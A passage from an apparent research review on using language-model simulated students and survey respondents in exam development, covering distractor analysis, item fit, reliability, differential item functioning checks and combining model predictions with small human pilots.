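Chen and colleagues deliberately kept the role descriptions minimal, so their study provides little evidence about prompts that list a student's missing skills. Training on students' answers may be more promising. Ormerod, whose trained model reached a correlation of 0.45 with real discrimination, considers the method particularly effective for predicting discrimination. Students' answers show who succeeds on an item, which is what discrimination depends on. When Chen's team trained a small language model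 to predict discrimination directly from the items' text, the within-level correlation was only 0.014, and Ormerod had no more success with that approach. The two studies used different items, so nobody has yet shown that training on students' answers would work on the Cambridge items.

### Comparing the wrong answers

A developer who compares a model's choices with students' should leave out the correct option first. Suppose the choices on one item look like this:

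| Option | Students | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 40% | 90% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
| C | 20% | 6% |
| D | 10% | 2% |

Over all four options, the correlation between the two columns is 0.77, almost entirely because A is the most popular choice in both. Over the three distractors alone, the correlation is zero. A correlation based on only three options is extremely unstable, so the developer has to average it over many items.

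A simpler check is how often the model's top wrong answer is also the students' most common one. With three distractors, random choice would match on a third of the items. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, add a score that gives partial credit by dividing the share of students who chose the model's wrong answer by the share who chose the most popular wrong answer. In the example, the model's top wrong answer is C, which scores 20 / 30, or 0.67. But a model that picked a distractor at random would also average 0.67 on this item, because B scores 1 and D scores 0.33. The score is hard to interpret unless the developer calculates this baseline too.

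The developer may also want to know whether each distractor attracts anyone. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) cites a common guideline that a distractor should attract about 5% of test takers, except on items that more than 90% get right. A model's probabilities are poorly suited to this check because they depend on the temperature setting. If a model's scores for four options are 6, 3, 1 and 0, the last option gets 4% at a temperature of 2, which fails the guideline, but 8% at a temperature of 3, which passes.

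### Whether models make students' mistakes

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk compared models from the Qwen and Llama families with students on 3,202 four-option questions in six subject areas. For the five models in their main comparison, the probabilities the models gave to the letters A to D had a correlation of 0.28 to 0.37 with students' choices among the distractors. When a model answered wrongly, it picked the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, compared with the third expected if it picked a distractor at random. This fell to 39% to 44% when the researchers scored the text of each option separately, without showing the model the other options.

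No model could have matched on every question, because some questions had answers from only about 50 students. If 60% of those students were right, only 20 chose a distractor, and one or two of them could decide which distractor was most popular.

The larger models matched students slightly more often but made far fewer mistakes. The largest Qwen model got 435 questions wrong, and the smallest got 1,781 wrong. A developer who relies on a strong model's real mistakes therefore learns nothing about the distractors of most items.

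Role-play produces more mistakes, but they do not seem to be more like students' mistakes. Acquaye and colleagues compared the most popular wrong answer in their simulated classes with the one that NAEP reports for real students. The two matched on about 31% to 47% of the items, depending on the model, and least often in algebra. The paper gives chance as 25% for items with four options, but only three of the options are wrong, so chance is a third and the worst models did no better than guessing. Some of the simulated classes predicted facility with correlations above 0.70, so a simulation can predict fairly well how many students will get an item wrong while being poor at predicting which wrong answer will be most popular.

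On 502 of the Cambridge items, Chen's team found a match of 54%, compared with 35% for random choice after allowing for ties. How often the models chose each distractor correlated at 0.32 with how often people did. These results are better than those of Säuberli's team, who found that few models beat a baseline that treats all the distractors on an item alike.

But a developer also has to know which students choose a distractor, because one that attracts strong students may be a second right answer. The researchers measured how much more each distractor attracted weaker test takers than stronger ones, and the models' results correlated with people's at only 0.09. If an item has two defensible answers, simulated responses could therefore show that a distractor is tempting without showing that the best students are the ones choosing it.

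Items with written answers have a similar problem. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a trade-off between variety and realism. Some models produced many different errors, including ones that students rarely make, while others came closer to the errors seen in class. The first kind of model is more useful for listing possible errors in a marking guide, and the second for estimating how often they will occur. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models that were meant to hold a misconception tended to drop it after any corrective signal and solve the problem correctly. Simulated students could therefore do too well on items with hints or several linked parts, although the researchers studied tutoring, not test items.

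### Which decisions would change

The clearest evidence on how a developer would use simulated answers comes from a survey. *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) used 14 questions on which Korean adults rated their own digital skills, seven about computers and seven about mobile devices. One was the statement "I can send files on a PC to other people over the Internet", with four possible answers from "not at all" to "very much". Adults' ratings of themselves have no right answers, so the results do not show how well simulated students would do in an exam.

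The human data came from 6,245 people. For the simulation, Song and Hong gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b descriptions of 1,300 invented people, matched to the population by age, education, region and sex. The model answered each question in a separate request. The researchers then asked what a developer would have decided from each set of answers.

| Decision | From people's answers | From simulated answers | Same decision? |
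|---|---|---|---|
| Answer categories, computers | Keep all four | Merge the lowest two | No |
| Answer categories, mobile devices | Keep all four | Merge the lowest two | No |
| Range of items, computers | Add easier and harder items | Add only harder items | No |
| Range of items, mobile devices | Add harder items, but some people are at the bottom of the scale | Add harder items | Partly |
| Items to review for poor fit | None | None | Yes |

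The first four rows differ because the simulated people almost never chose the lowest category. They used it in 0.2% of their answers about computers and 0.3% of their answers about mobile devices, compared with 21.5% and 13.7% of real people's answers. About 14% of real people chose "not at all" for every computer question, and no simulated person did.

Merging the two lowest categories would have damaged the scale, because it would no longer have separated people who can barely do a task from people who cannot do it at all. When Song and Hong merged them in the human data, the share of people with the lowest possible score on the computer questions rose from 14% to 26%. The separation index, which compares the spread of people's abilities with the error in measuring them, fell from 3.3 to 2.3.

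Changing the prompt did little to restore the missing answers. Removing an instruction to avoid stereotypes and reversing the order of the categories had almost no effect. Adding details of each person's access to and use of devices raised the lowest category's share to about 1.3% of answers. When the description said a person had not used the internet in the past month, the model chose "not at all" for only 17% of the computer questions and usually chose "not really" instead. Real people who reported the same chose "not at all" for 78%.

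On an exam item worth two points, the lowest category is a score of zero, the equivalent of "not at all" on a rating scale. If simulated students rarely score zero, a developer might conclude that the marking guide doesn't need to distinguish between zero and one. WestEd's simulated weak students wrote better answers than they should have, which suggests that this could happen. Song and Hong advise developers to report how often each category occurs and how many simulated people give the lowest or highest answer to every item. They also advise against changing the categories based on simulated answers alone.

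### Item fit

The last row of the table is less reassuring than it looks. To decide which items to review, Song and Hong used infit, a statistic that compares the errors in an IRT model's predictions with the errors one would expect:

infit = sum of (answer − predicted answer)² / sum of expected variances

Suppose the Rasch model gives each of ten students an 80% chance of answering an item correctly. The expected variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16 per student and 1.6 in total. If eight students succeed, the squared errors also add up to 1.6 and infit is 1. If only five succeed, infit is 2.1, and the item needs a review because the answers don't follow ability as they should. If all ten succeed, infit is 0.25 because the answers vary less than the model predicts.

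Song and Hong flagged items with an infit of 1.30 or more. They calibrated the human and simulated answers separately, and neither set produced any flags. The simulated answers therefore produced no false flags, but the comparison could not show whether they would reveal a bad item, because no item fitted badly in the human data.

The simulated answers fit poorly when the researchers fixed the item difficulties at their human values. Twelve of the 14 items then had an infit between 0.45 and 0.68, compared with 0.80 to 1.27 for people. The other two, which asked about removing malware, had values of 1.46 and 1.78 because the model's answers made this task seem much harder than people said it was. A calibration based only on simulated answers had hidden both problems by spreading the items much further apart on the scale. A developer therefore needs some human results for the same or similar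 items to notice that simulated answers are too predictable.

### Why high consistency can be a warning sign

Developers often report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far the answers to a set of items rise and fall together. For k items, it is:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

For example, if seven items each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.7, the total score has a variance of 7 + 42 × 0.7, or 36.4. Alpha is then 7/6 × (1 − 7 / 36.4), or 0.94, which most developers would consider excellent.

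If every answer moves halfway towards the average for its item, all the variances fall to a quarter of their old values, their ratio stays the same and alpha is still 0.94. Alpha therefore cannot show that the weakest and strongest people are missing. Roughly this happened in the Korean data, where the variances of the items and of the total scores both fell by about half. Alpha was 0.94 for the simulated answers on both sets of questions, against 0.97 and 0.94 for people. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) therefore uses alpha to compare simulated answers with human ones, but not as proof, on its own, that the simulated answers are valid.

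An alpha well above the human value is a worse sign, because it can mean that the model is deriving every answer from the same few words in the prompt. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated people from real participants in a European attitude survey and asked them 15 questions. The descriptions explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real people's. The real answers varied in nearly ten independent ways and the simulated ones in about five. They conclude that a model gives the answer typical of a description, even though real people who fit that description differ from one another.

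The same tendency can make separate abilities harder to tell apart. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees on questionnaires about work. They checked whether related subscales, such as energy at work and dedication to it, measured different things. On average, 67% of subscale pairs failed this check in the simulated data and 33% in the human data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore mark a model down if its alpha is higher or lower than the human value.

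These were surveys too, but the mechanism could easily affect a simulated exam. If a prompt describes a student as weak and the model applies that label to every item, the student will fail nearly all the hard items and pass nearly all the easy ones. Real weak students sometimes know something unexpected, and strong ones make careless mistakes. Without these exceptions, nearly every item will seem to separate strong students from weak ones, even those that would not in a real class. In one example cited by Song and Hong, Johnson and colleagues found that simulated answers to new items in a questionnaire on social and emotional skills gave far higher discrimination values than human answers did.

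### Measuring agreement on decisions

A developer who has data from an earlier pilot can test whether simulated answers lead to the same decisions as students' answers by applying the programme's usual rules to both. The percentage of items on which the decisions agree is misleading because most items pass. Suppose the rules flag 15 of 100 items based on students' answers and 15 based on simulated answers, but only 4 items are on both lists. The decisions agree on those 4 items and on the 74 that are on neither list, so agreement is 78%. Two lists of 15 items drawn at random would give 74.5% agreement on average.

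Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.78 − 0.745) / 0.255, or 0.14, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The developer should also report the two kinds of disagreement separately, because the 11 items that only the simulated answers flagged would waste reviewers' time, while the 11 that only the students' answers flagged would go into the test with their faults.

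## Checking results for different groups of students

An item can be suitably hard and separate strong students from weak ones, yet still be unfair to some students. A wordy mathematics problem may cause most of a class no trouble but stop an equally good mathematics student who is still learning English. Test developers look for such items by checking for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when students of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly.

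### Unequal groups and unequal items

A gap between two groups' average results is not DIF. In this invented example, 400 students from each group answer one item.

| | Group A correct | Group B correct |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker students | 40 of 100 (40%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| Stronger students | 240 of 300 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| All students | 280 of 400 (70%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

Group A's success rate is 20 percentage points higher, but only because more of its students are strong. Equally able students have the same chance of answering correctly in both groups, so the item has no differential item functioning (DIF). The gap may reflect unequal teaching, but rewriting the item would not close it. DIF can also exist without any gap in results, for example when a stronger group does no better on an item than a weaker one.

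Developers usually judge ability by students' total scores on the same test, so a check for differential item functioning (DIF) finds only items that stand out from the rest. If every item in a science test contained needlessly hard English, English learners' total scores would fall too, and no single item would stand out.

### The Mantel–Haenszel check

The usual check sorts students into bands of similar ability and compares the groups within each band. Developers call the group that may have an advantage the reference group and the other one the focal group. Suppose that in one band, 60 of 100 reference students and 45 of 100 focal students answer correctly. The odds of success are 60/40, or 1.50, for the reference group and 45/55, or 0.82, for the focal group. Their ratio is:

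α = (60 / 40) / (45 / 55) = 1.83

The US testing organisation ETS converts this ratio to its delta scale:

MH D-DIF = −2.35 × ln(α) = −2.35 × 0.606 = −1.42

A negative value means the item favours the reference group. In the Rasch model, ln(α) is the difference in the item's difficulty between the two groups, so this item is about 0.61 logits harder for the focal group.

Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, give the rules for judging the size of the result, ignoring the sign:

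| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| A (negligible) | Below 1, or not significantly different from zero |
| B (intermediate) | At least 1 and significantly different from zero, but below 1.5 or not significantly above 1 |
| C (large) | At least 1.5 and significantly above 1 |

The example falls into category B, though only just. With 200 students, the 95% interval runs from about −2.74 to −0.10.

Real checks pool many bands (Maeda and Lu use ten). For each band, the developer multiplies the reference group's number of right answers by the focal group's number of wrong answers, then divides by the number of students in the band. The developer adds up the results and divides the total by the same sum with right and wrong answers swapped, which gives the pooled odds ratio. This ratio can miss an item that favours one group among weak students and the other among strong ones, because the gaps cancel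 out. Logistic regression can detect such items if it predicts success from ability, group and the interaction between them.

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, measured how often methods for detecting differential item functioning (DIF) produce false alarms. They compared random samples of students with other students from the same exam, 50 times for each of two exams, so any flag was due to chance. The Mantel–Haenszel check flagged several items in 8% to 10% of the runs. Logistic regression produced no false alarms on a university entrance exam, but on a chemistry test it repeatedly flagged three items, all with item-total correlations of 0.11 or less. A developer should therefore check how well each item separates stronger from weaker students before checking for DIF.

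### What a group label in a prompt does

Simulated examinees have no gender, first language or disability unless the prompt gives them one. If that label doesn't change the model's answers, every item will pass a check for group differences, but this isn't evidence that the items are fair to real students. If the label does change the answers, the difference comes from the model's training text about the group, which may reflect a stereotype, and not from how students in that group answered the item. Acquaye and colleagues varied their simulated students' names by race and gender to improve the overall difficulty estimates, but didn't test whether the groups differed as real ones do.

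Most of the evidence on group labels comes from surveys, which are only an indirect guide to exams.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared 37 models with Lithuanian employees. They changed only one field in each simulated person's profile. The table shows how far the models' answers moved on average across 12 scales, in standard deviations of the human scores.

| Field changed | Shift in models' answers | Difference between real groups |
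|---|---|---|
| Manager or not | 0.49 | 0.46, significant on 7 of 12 scales |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.44, not significant on any scale |
| Gender | 0.06 | Not significant on any scale |

The models therefore reproduced the difference between managers and other staff fairly well. Their answers also showed a gender effect that the human data did not support, but it was tiny, and for 7 of the 37 models, answers varied no more with gender than from run to run. With only 263 employees, the survey could not have detected a real difference that small. The variation between models is a more serious problem for a developer, since changing the role moved one model's answers by 0.18 standard deviations and another's by 0.98.

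A benchmark of American and international surveys gave much worse results. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models' answers with real people's answers to 10 questions about social attitudes in the United States and 16 about values in 63 countries. It measured how much of the variation in answers was explained by group membership. Political leaning accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but for up to 67% in the simulated answers. The models exaggerated the importance of group membership for nearly every combination of question and group, and the larger models were no better than the smallest.

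These exaggerations would have changed decisions. When Chen, Zhu and Zheng used the simulated answers to choose which group to target, the choice was wrong in 50% to 72% of cases. In up to 41% of cases on the international questions, the models also produced divisions between groups that did not exist among real people.

The two projects may have reached different results because models rely on stereotypes more when answering questions about political attitudes than questions about work. The Lithuanian profiles were also more detailed, so the models had more than a few demographic labels to use. But Suchecki and Florès, who built their simulated people from real survey participants, also found that the descriptions explained far too much of the variation in the simulated answers.

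Models can exaggerate the differences between groups while making the people within each group too similar. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* reports that simulated nonbinary, Middle Eastern and Hispanic people described themselves in less varied terms than other simulated people did. *SimBench* (2025) found that models predicted specific demographic groups' answers less accurately than the general population's, on questions chosen because groups differed most on them. Exaggerated gaps between groups and overly similar answers within them could both make a fair question look unfair in a check for differential item functioning (DIF).

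*Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas* provides the survey evidence closest to an item review. It had four models answer a depression questionnaire as people from different demographic groups. A differential item functioning (DIF) analysis of the simulated answers showed differences between men and women, but the pattern did not match the one in human data.

### Why simulated students cannot fill a small group

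A developer who has answers from only 60 students in a group might want to add simulated ones. The combined group's answers would then differ from the reference group's partly because a language model produced some of them.

Zeinfeld and colleagues collected 120 sets of answers from six chatbots on a 22-item chemistry test that 931 high school students had taken, and on a 40-item section of a university entrance exam. Using logistic regression, they flagged 10 items on each test as working differently for chatbots and equally able students. On the chemistry test, the chatbots had an advantage on items that catch students with common misconceptions, and a disadvantage on some items with diagrams or long calculations. If chatbots made up part of the focal group, an item with a diagram could look unfair to that group even if the students in it had no trouble with the item.

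The chatbots did not role-play as students, and the pool mixed older models with much stronger new ones. Role-play might change which items stand out, but a developer would need real students' answers to check whether it removed the problem.

### Predicting DIF from the text of exam items

A trained model might predict DIF without simulating students. Maeda and Lu tried this with 42,180 English and mathematics items for grades 3 to 11 that US students had answered. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on about 80% of the items to predict each item's DIF results from its text, and tested it on about 10%.

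The table shows how much of the variation in DIF the predictions explained. Some of that variation is sampling error, which no model could predict, so the last column gives a rough upper limit on how much a model could explain, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Groups compared | Focal students per item | Variation explained | Rough upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | 1,323 | 32% | 73% |
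| Asian and White | 253 | 20% | 59% |
| Hispanic and White | 1,014 | 16% | 60% |
| Lower and higher socioeconomic status | 1,404 | 12% | 52% |
| Black and White | 244 | 11% | 39% |
| With and without disabilities | 324 | 11% | 49% |
| English learners and others | 438 | 8% | 83% |
| Native American and White | 166 | 4% | Close to zero |

The result for English learners is the most worrying. Their DIF values varied more than any other group's, and little of that variation was sampling error, yet the model explained only 8% of it, possibly because the researchers had to leave out reading passages, images and audio, which may contain much of the language burden. For Native American students, the human results were so imprecise that the trial provides almost no evidence about the method.

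Maeda and Lu also identified the words that most influenced the predictions. "Narrator", "summarize" and "feelings" pointed towards items that favoured girls, while "growth", "decay" and "rounded" pointed towards items that favoured boys. Most of these words reflect what the item tests. If girls write better than boys with the same total score, writing items will show DIF even though the test is supposed to measure writing, and removing them would make the test worse.

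The influence of other words is harder to justify. One item mentioned walking dogs, and the model linked that phrase to an advantage for students without disabilities, possibly because some students with disabilities cannot walk a dog. But this is only a correlation, so changing the phrase might not change how students do. Many of the influential words, such as "a" and "two", had no obvious relevance.

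All the items had gone through a fairness review before any student saw them. The model therefore had few examples of obvious bias to learn from, and Maeda and Lu warn that it may miss such bias in AI-written items.

### Students in other countries and other languages

*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, in which ten models rated Brazilian exam items, also tested the effect of group labels. For four of the models, prompts included "students in" followed by the name of one of seven countries. The average ratings differed between countries by only about 0.35 points on the 10-point scale, or roughly a quarter of a unit of b.

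The researchers then compared the ratings with each country's reading rank in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Only Llama 3.2, the smallest model, followed the ranking closely. If rank 1 means the best result, as it normally does, the model wrongly rated the items as easier for students in weaker countries. The researchers had no results for these items from students outside Brazil, so they could not check whether any shift on a particular item was right. They advise keeping demographic and geographic labels out of prompts used for real tests.

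Naming a country in the prompt also gives a model little information about what schools there have taught by a given grade. Listing the topics students have covered might work better, but researchers do not appear to have compared simulated students under two curricula with real students. TIMSS data would suit that comparison, because students in dozens of countries answer the same items.

Translated tests raise another problem, because models are better at some languages than others. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tests only models, not students, on two sets of questions that AI researchers use to compare them. On the mathematics problems in MGSM, an average of 48% of the items showed significant DIF between English and another language, and the rate was 63% for Swahili and Telugu. The average change in difficulty was 1.14 logits, or about 2.7 on the ETS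 scale, which is well above the threshold for large DIF. A developer who piloted a Swahili translation on models could therefore mistake the models' weakness in Swahili for a fault in the translation.

### Second-language learners and students with disabilities

Research on simulated second-language learners has mostly looked at how models write and interpret sentences, not at how they answer exam items. *Dango* (2026) compared essays by models and by Japanese learners of English. Two Japanese models rarely made grammar mistakes, and GPT-4o made too many. The paper's own model, whose training started with Japanese alone, had the most realistic mix of errors, although it was slightly closer to the mix made by Korean learners than by Japanese learners.

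*Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025) found that models interpreted some ambiguous English sentences more like native speakers than like Chinese-speaking learners. If simulated learners understand a question too well, the check will miss wording that confuses real learners. If they make too many mistakes, as GPT-4o did in its essays, the check will flag wording that causes no trouble.

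There is even less evidence for students with disabilities. Researchers do not seem to have published a trial that compares how simulated and real students with disabilities answer exam items. The closest evidence is *Who Gets Left Behind?* (2025), which tested whether 17 models took disabilities into account when answering everyday questions. The models often overlooked speech, developmental and mental health conditions, and most gave little detailed guidance even when they mentioned a disability.

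A label such as "dyslexic" or "blind" also leaves out much of what happens in the exam room. A blind student may have to work from a spoken description of a graph, and a student with limited hand movement may lose time dragging objects across a screen. A model that receives the item as plain text has neither difficulty. Developers need to test the item with the screen reader, enlarged print or extra time that students will have.

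Simulated answers may also miss the students who struggle most, as they missed the lowest scorers in Song and Hong's survey. A group with many such students could then look much more capable than it is.

### Flagging wording for human reviewers

A model can flag a question that depends on outside knowledge without imitating a particular group of students. For example, one machine-written item for an English test made sense only to people who knew that the Eras Tour was a series of Taylor Swift concerts. A reviewer can check this kind of flag by reading the item.

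Stowe, Longwill and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Fairness Issues in Automatically Generated Testing Content*, tested this use at ETS. They used 601 texts that GPT-4 wrote for an English proficiency test and reviewers rejected for various reasons. Experts found fairness problems in 118 of them, mostly a need for outside knowledge or content that could upset test takers.

The prompt made a large difference. Asking a short, general question about bias uncovered none of the problems in an early trial, probably because mentioning a hospital visit or a concert does not seem biased outside an exam. The best method described problems already seen in this test, included worked examples and let GPT-4 revise its own instructions after mistakes. It reached an F1 score of just under 0.8 on familiar types of task, but no method scored above 0.46 on new types.

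Even these scores may overstate performance in everyday use, because half of the familiar texts in the final test had a fairness problem, compared with about a fifth of the whole collection. Across both final tests, the best method for familiar tasks found 59% of the upsetting content but only 24% of the texts that required outside knowledge. Current models may do better than GPT-4.

Supporters of this use can point out that human reviewers also miss problems, especially when they share a background with the writers. A model that catches a quarter of the knowledge problems is better than no second check, provided that the reviewers still read every item. But as with any automated screen, reviewers may come to treat an unflagged item as cleared. Stowe and colleagues warn against treating such a system as failproof, and the Center for Assessment (2026), a US non-profit that advises states on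 testing, also calls for rigorous expert review where AI helps to write tests. Reviewers could record their own judgements before they see the model's flags, so that the absence of a flag doesn't influence them.

A model may also help after a human pilot. When students' answers show that an item has DIF, reviewers often struggle to work out why, and a tool like Maeda and Lu's can highlight words that might explain it.

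### How much student data a DIF check needs

According to Maeda and Lu, a DIF check needs at least hundreds, and possibly thousands, of students per group for each item. The table shows why, using the example of an item that about half of each group gets right. The last column gives the chance that a check would put the item in category B or C if its true DIF value were −1.5.

| Students in each group | 95% margin of error on the ETS scale | Chance of a flag |
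|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±1.30 | 62% |
| 200 | ±0.92 | 86% |
| 500 | ±0.58 | 95% |
| 1,000 | ±0.41 | 99% |

With 100 students in each group, the check would miss more than a third of such items. Under the ETS rules, the missed items would fall into category A, because a result that is not statistically significant counts as negligible however large it is. A developer with a small sample should report the margin of error along with the category, because an A from 100 students is much weaker evidence of fairness than an A from 1,000.

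Many developers cannot get enough students from every group to check each one separately. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) compared men with everyone else, and students from underrepresented minorities with all others, because its sample was too small for finer groups. Merging groups can hide an item that disadvantages only one of them.

A developer who knows which groups matter can recruit extra students from them, or place the new items unscored in live exams and collect answers over several sittings. Along with the answers, the developer needs to record each student's first language, the curriculum they followed and any adjustments they had. For groups that are still too small, the developer can watch a few students work through the items and ask them what each question means. A dozen such interviews can reveal a misleading word or a diagram that a screen reader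 cannot describe, but they cannot measure DIF.

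## Combining model predictions with a smaller human pilot

A developer can use a model's predictions and still correct them with students' answers. One way is to treat each prediction as a starting estimate, or Bayesian prior, and update it with the pilot results. Another is prediction-powered inference, which starts from the students' results and uses the model only to reduce the random error that comes from which students happened to take the pilot. Both methods limit the harm from a poor model, as long as the developer knows how large the model's errors usually are.

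### How many students a prediction is worth

A prior consists of a best guess and a measure of its uncertainty. For a new item, the best guess is the predicted difficulty after linking to the human scale, and the uncertainty is the RMSE of similar predictions on old items the developer held out. Each estimate's weight is its information, which is 1 divided by its squared error.

In the Rasch model, one answer from a student of known ability carries P × (1 − P) units of information about an item's difficulty, where P is the student's chance of success. At a 50% chance, that is 0.25 units. A prediction is therefore worth this many students:

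students = (1 / RMSE²) / 0.25 = 4 / RMSE²

| RMSE of the linked prediction (logits) | Worth in students |
|---|---|
| 1.30 | 2.4 |
| 0.90 | 4.9 |
| 0.73 | 7.5 |
| 0.40 | 25 |

The values 0.90 and 0.73 are the errors that two Gemini models reached in the fraction trial with realistic skill profiles.

To combine a prediction with a pilot, the developer takes a weighted average of the two difficulty estimates. The pilot's weight is its number of students, and the prediction's weight is the number of students who would give an equally precise estimate. Suppose a model with an RMSE of 0.90, equivalent to 5 students, predicts a difficulty of 1.0, and 45 pilot students put the item at 0. The combined estimate is (5 × 1.0 + 45 × 0) / 50, or 0.1. With only five pilot students, it would be 0.5. The prediction therefore matters most when each item has few answers. To match the precision of a 100-student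 pilot, a developer with a prediction equivalent to 7.5 students would still need 92 or 93 students.

These figures assume that the errors average zero, that they are as large on new items as on old ones, and that the developer knows each student's ability exactly. In practice, an answer usually provides less than 0.25 units of information, so the prediction is worth more students. If abilities vary around the item's difficulty with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the average answer provides 0.21 units, and a prediction with an RMSE of 0.73 is worth about 9 students. For an item that students have a 90% chance of solving, the same prediction is worth about 21. But models often mispredict the difficulty of very easy and very hard items, so their RMSE on those items may be larger.

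The calculation also treats each item separately. A pilot's random errors on different items partly cancel out over a whole test, but if a model makes every fraction item look 1.5 logits too easy, those errors add up.

A developer without a model can still use the average difficulty of similar old items as a prior. If item difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 logit, this average gives as much information about a new item's difficulty as testing it on 4 students. The table shows what a model adds, assuming the developer uses regression to convert its predictions.

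| Correlation with human difficulty | RMSE | Worth in students | Gain over the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 21 | 17 |

A correlation of 0.5, which is better than most untrained models achieve, saves little more than one student per item.

Predictions may be more useful for deciding which students should answer an item. An average student has a 12% chance of solving an item with a difficulty of 2 logits, so their answer provides 0.10 units of information. If the developer instead gives the item to students whose ability matches its predicted difficulty, each answer provides 0.21 units, about twice as much, even when the prediction is wrong by 0.9 logits. The prediction isn't used in the difficulty estimate itself, so an error only makes the pilot less efficient. The developer needs to know the students' abilities beforehand,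 for example from the rest of a live test.

### Why an overconfident prior does harm

Suppose the true RMSE is 0.90, but the developer believes it is 0.40, perhaps because the old items were unusually easy to predict. The prediction then gets the weight of 25 students instead of 5. The table shows the effect on a pilot with 50 students.

| Method | Error the developer reports | Actual typical error |
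|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Prior with the correct RMSE (0.90) | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Prior with the wrong RMSE (0.40) | 0.23 | 0.35 |

With the wrong RMSE, the estimates look more precise than the pilot's but are only as accurate as those from a pilot with 32 students. The harm is greatest on items with a hidden misconception. If the model predicts a difficulty of −1 logits and the true difficulty is +1, the correctly weighted prior makes the item look about 0.2 logits too easy, while the prior based on the wrong RMSE makes it look about 0.7 logits too easy.

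It is easy to give simulated students too much weight, because a large simulated class has almost no random error. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, give an example that applies well to a test question. Human answers give a proportion with a standard error of 5 percentage points, as a pilot of 100 students would. Simulated answers have a standard error of 1 point but are wrong by 10 points on average. Weighting the two by their random error alone gives the simulation 96% of the weight. When the 10-point bias is also taken into account, the best weight for the simulation is 20%.

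### An audit of priors from language models

In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), Zou and Liu tested how well language models supply priors for regressions, such as predicting house prices from a few features, rather than for test items. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite how strongly each feature should affect the outcome and how uncertain that guess was. They then fitted the regressions to small samples, starting at 20 cases, and compared the results with those from the best standard priors, which are centered on no effect.

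The models' guesses clearly helped on one of four benchmarks, where they reduced the prediction error by 5.8%. They helped marginally on two and made predictions worse on the fourth, mostly because of a few extreme cases. When Zou and Liu extended the comparison to 18 other problems, the guesses improved predictions on six and worsened them on four.

Averaging 20 replies was no more accurate than using a single reply, because the errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated requests, rewordings and the two companies' models. A test developer who treated the replies as independent would greatly overestimate how informative they are. If one prediction has an RMSE of 0.90, the average of 20 independent predictions would have an RMSE of 0.20 and be about as informative as a pilot with 100 students, but 20 replies with nearly identical errors are still only about as informative as a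 pilot with 5.

The models' stated uncertainty was also unreliable. Their ranges contained the true value between 10% and 100% of the time, depending on the problem. When Zou and Liu used the data to decide how much to trust each guess, a wrong guess did about a quarter as much harm as under a standard fixed-width prior. They also tried a rule that either accepted or rejected a prior completely, but it accepted a harmful one. It was safer to mix the model's prior with a vaguer one and use the data to adjust the weight of each.

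A test developer can let the data decide in a similar way. The gaps between predictions and pilot results contain both the model's errors and the pilot's own random error, so:

model's RMSE² = (typical gap)² − (pilot's standard error)²

If the root-mean-square gap between the model's predictions and the pilot's estimates is 0.95 logits over 60 items, and the pilot's standard error is 0.30, the model's RMSE is √(0.95² − 0.30²), or about 0.90. The developer should use this value rather than an error estimate generated by the model.

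Evidence from questionnaires is more encouraging. In *When Respondents Are Scarce*, Feng, Shafiei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reword questions, measured how similar the questions were in meaning, and turned the similarities into priors for how strongly each question reflects the trait it is meant to measure. With these priors, 50 respondents gave estimates as precise as 70 to 82 respondents did without them. Precise here means that the range of plausible values was narrow, and the researchers warn that a tight prior can narrow the range without making it correct. In two large public surveys, where they could check accuracy, the errors also fell. The method also relied on the researchers' own plan for which question measured which trait, so the language model supplied only part of the information.

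### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the model's predictions for individual students. The developer needs a pilot group and a much larger group from the same population, with the same background information on everyone, such as earlier test scores. The model predicts each student's chance of answering the item correctly, and the developer calculates:

estimate = pilot facility + λ × (model's mean for the large group − model's mean for the pilot group)

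Suppose 55 of 100 pilot students answer correctly. The model predicted 70% for those students and 66% for the large group, and the weight λ is 0.9. The estimate is 55 + 0.9 × (66 − 70), or 51.4%. The model's prediction for the pilot students was 15 points too high, but the same error appears in both of its averages and cancels out in the subtraction. The remaining 4-point difference suggests that the pilot group was slightly stronger than the population.

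How much this helps depends on ρ, the correlation between predicted and actual answers among students taking the same item. With the best weight and a very large second group, the variance of the estimate falls to (1 − ρ²) times its value with the pilot alone.

| ρ | Variance compared with the pilot alone | 100 pilot students count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 110 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 133 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 196 |

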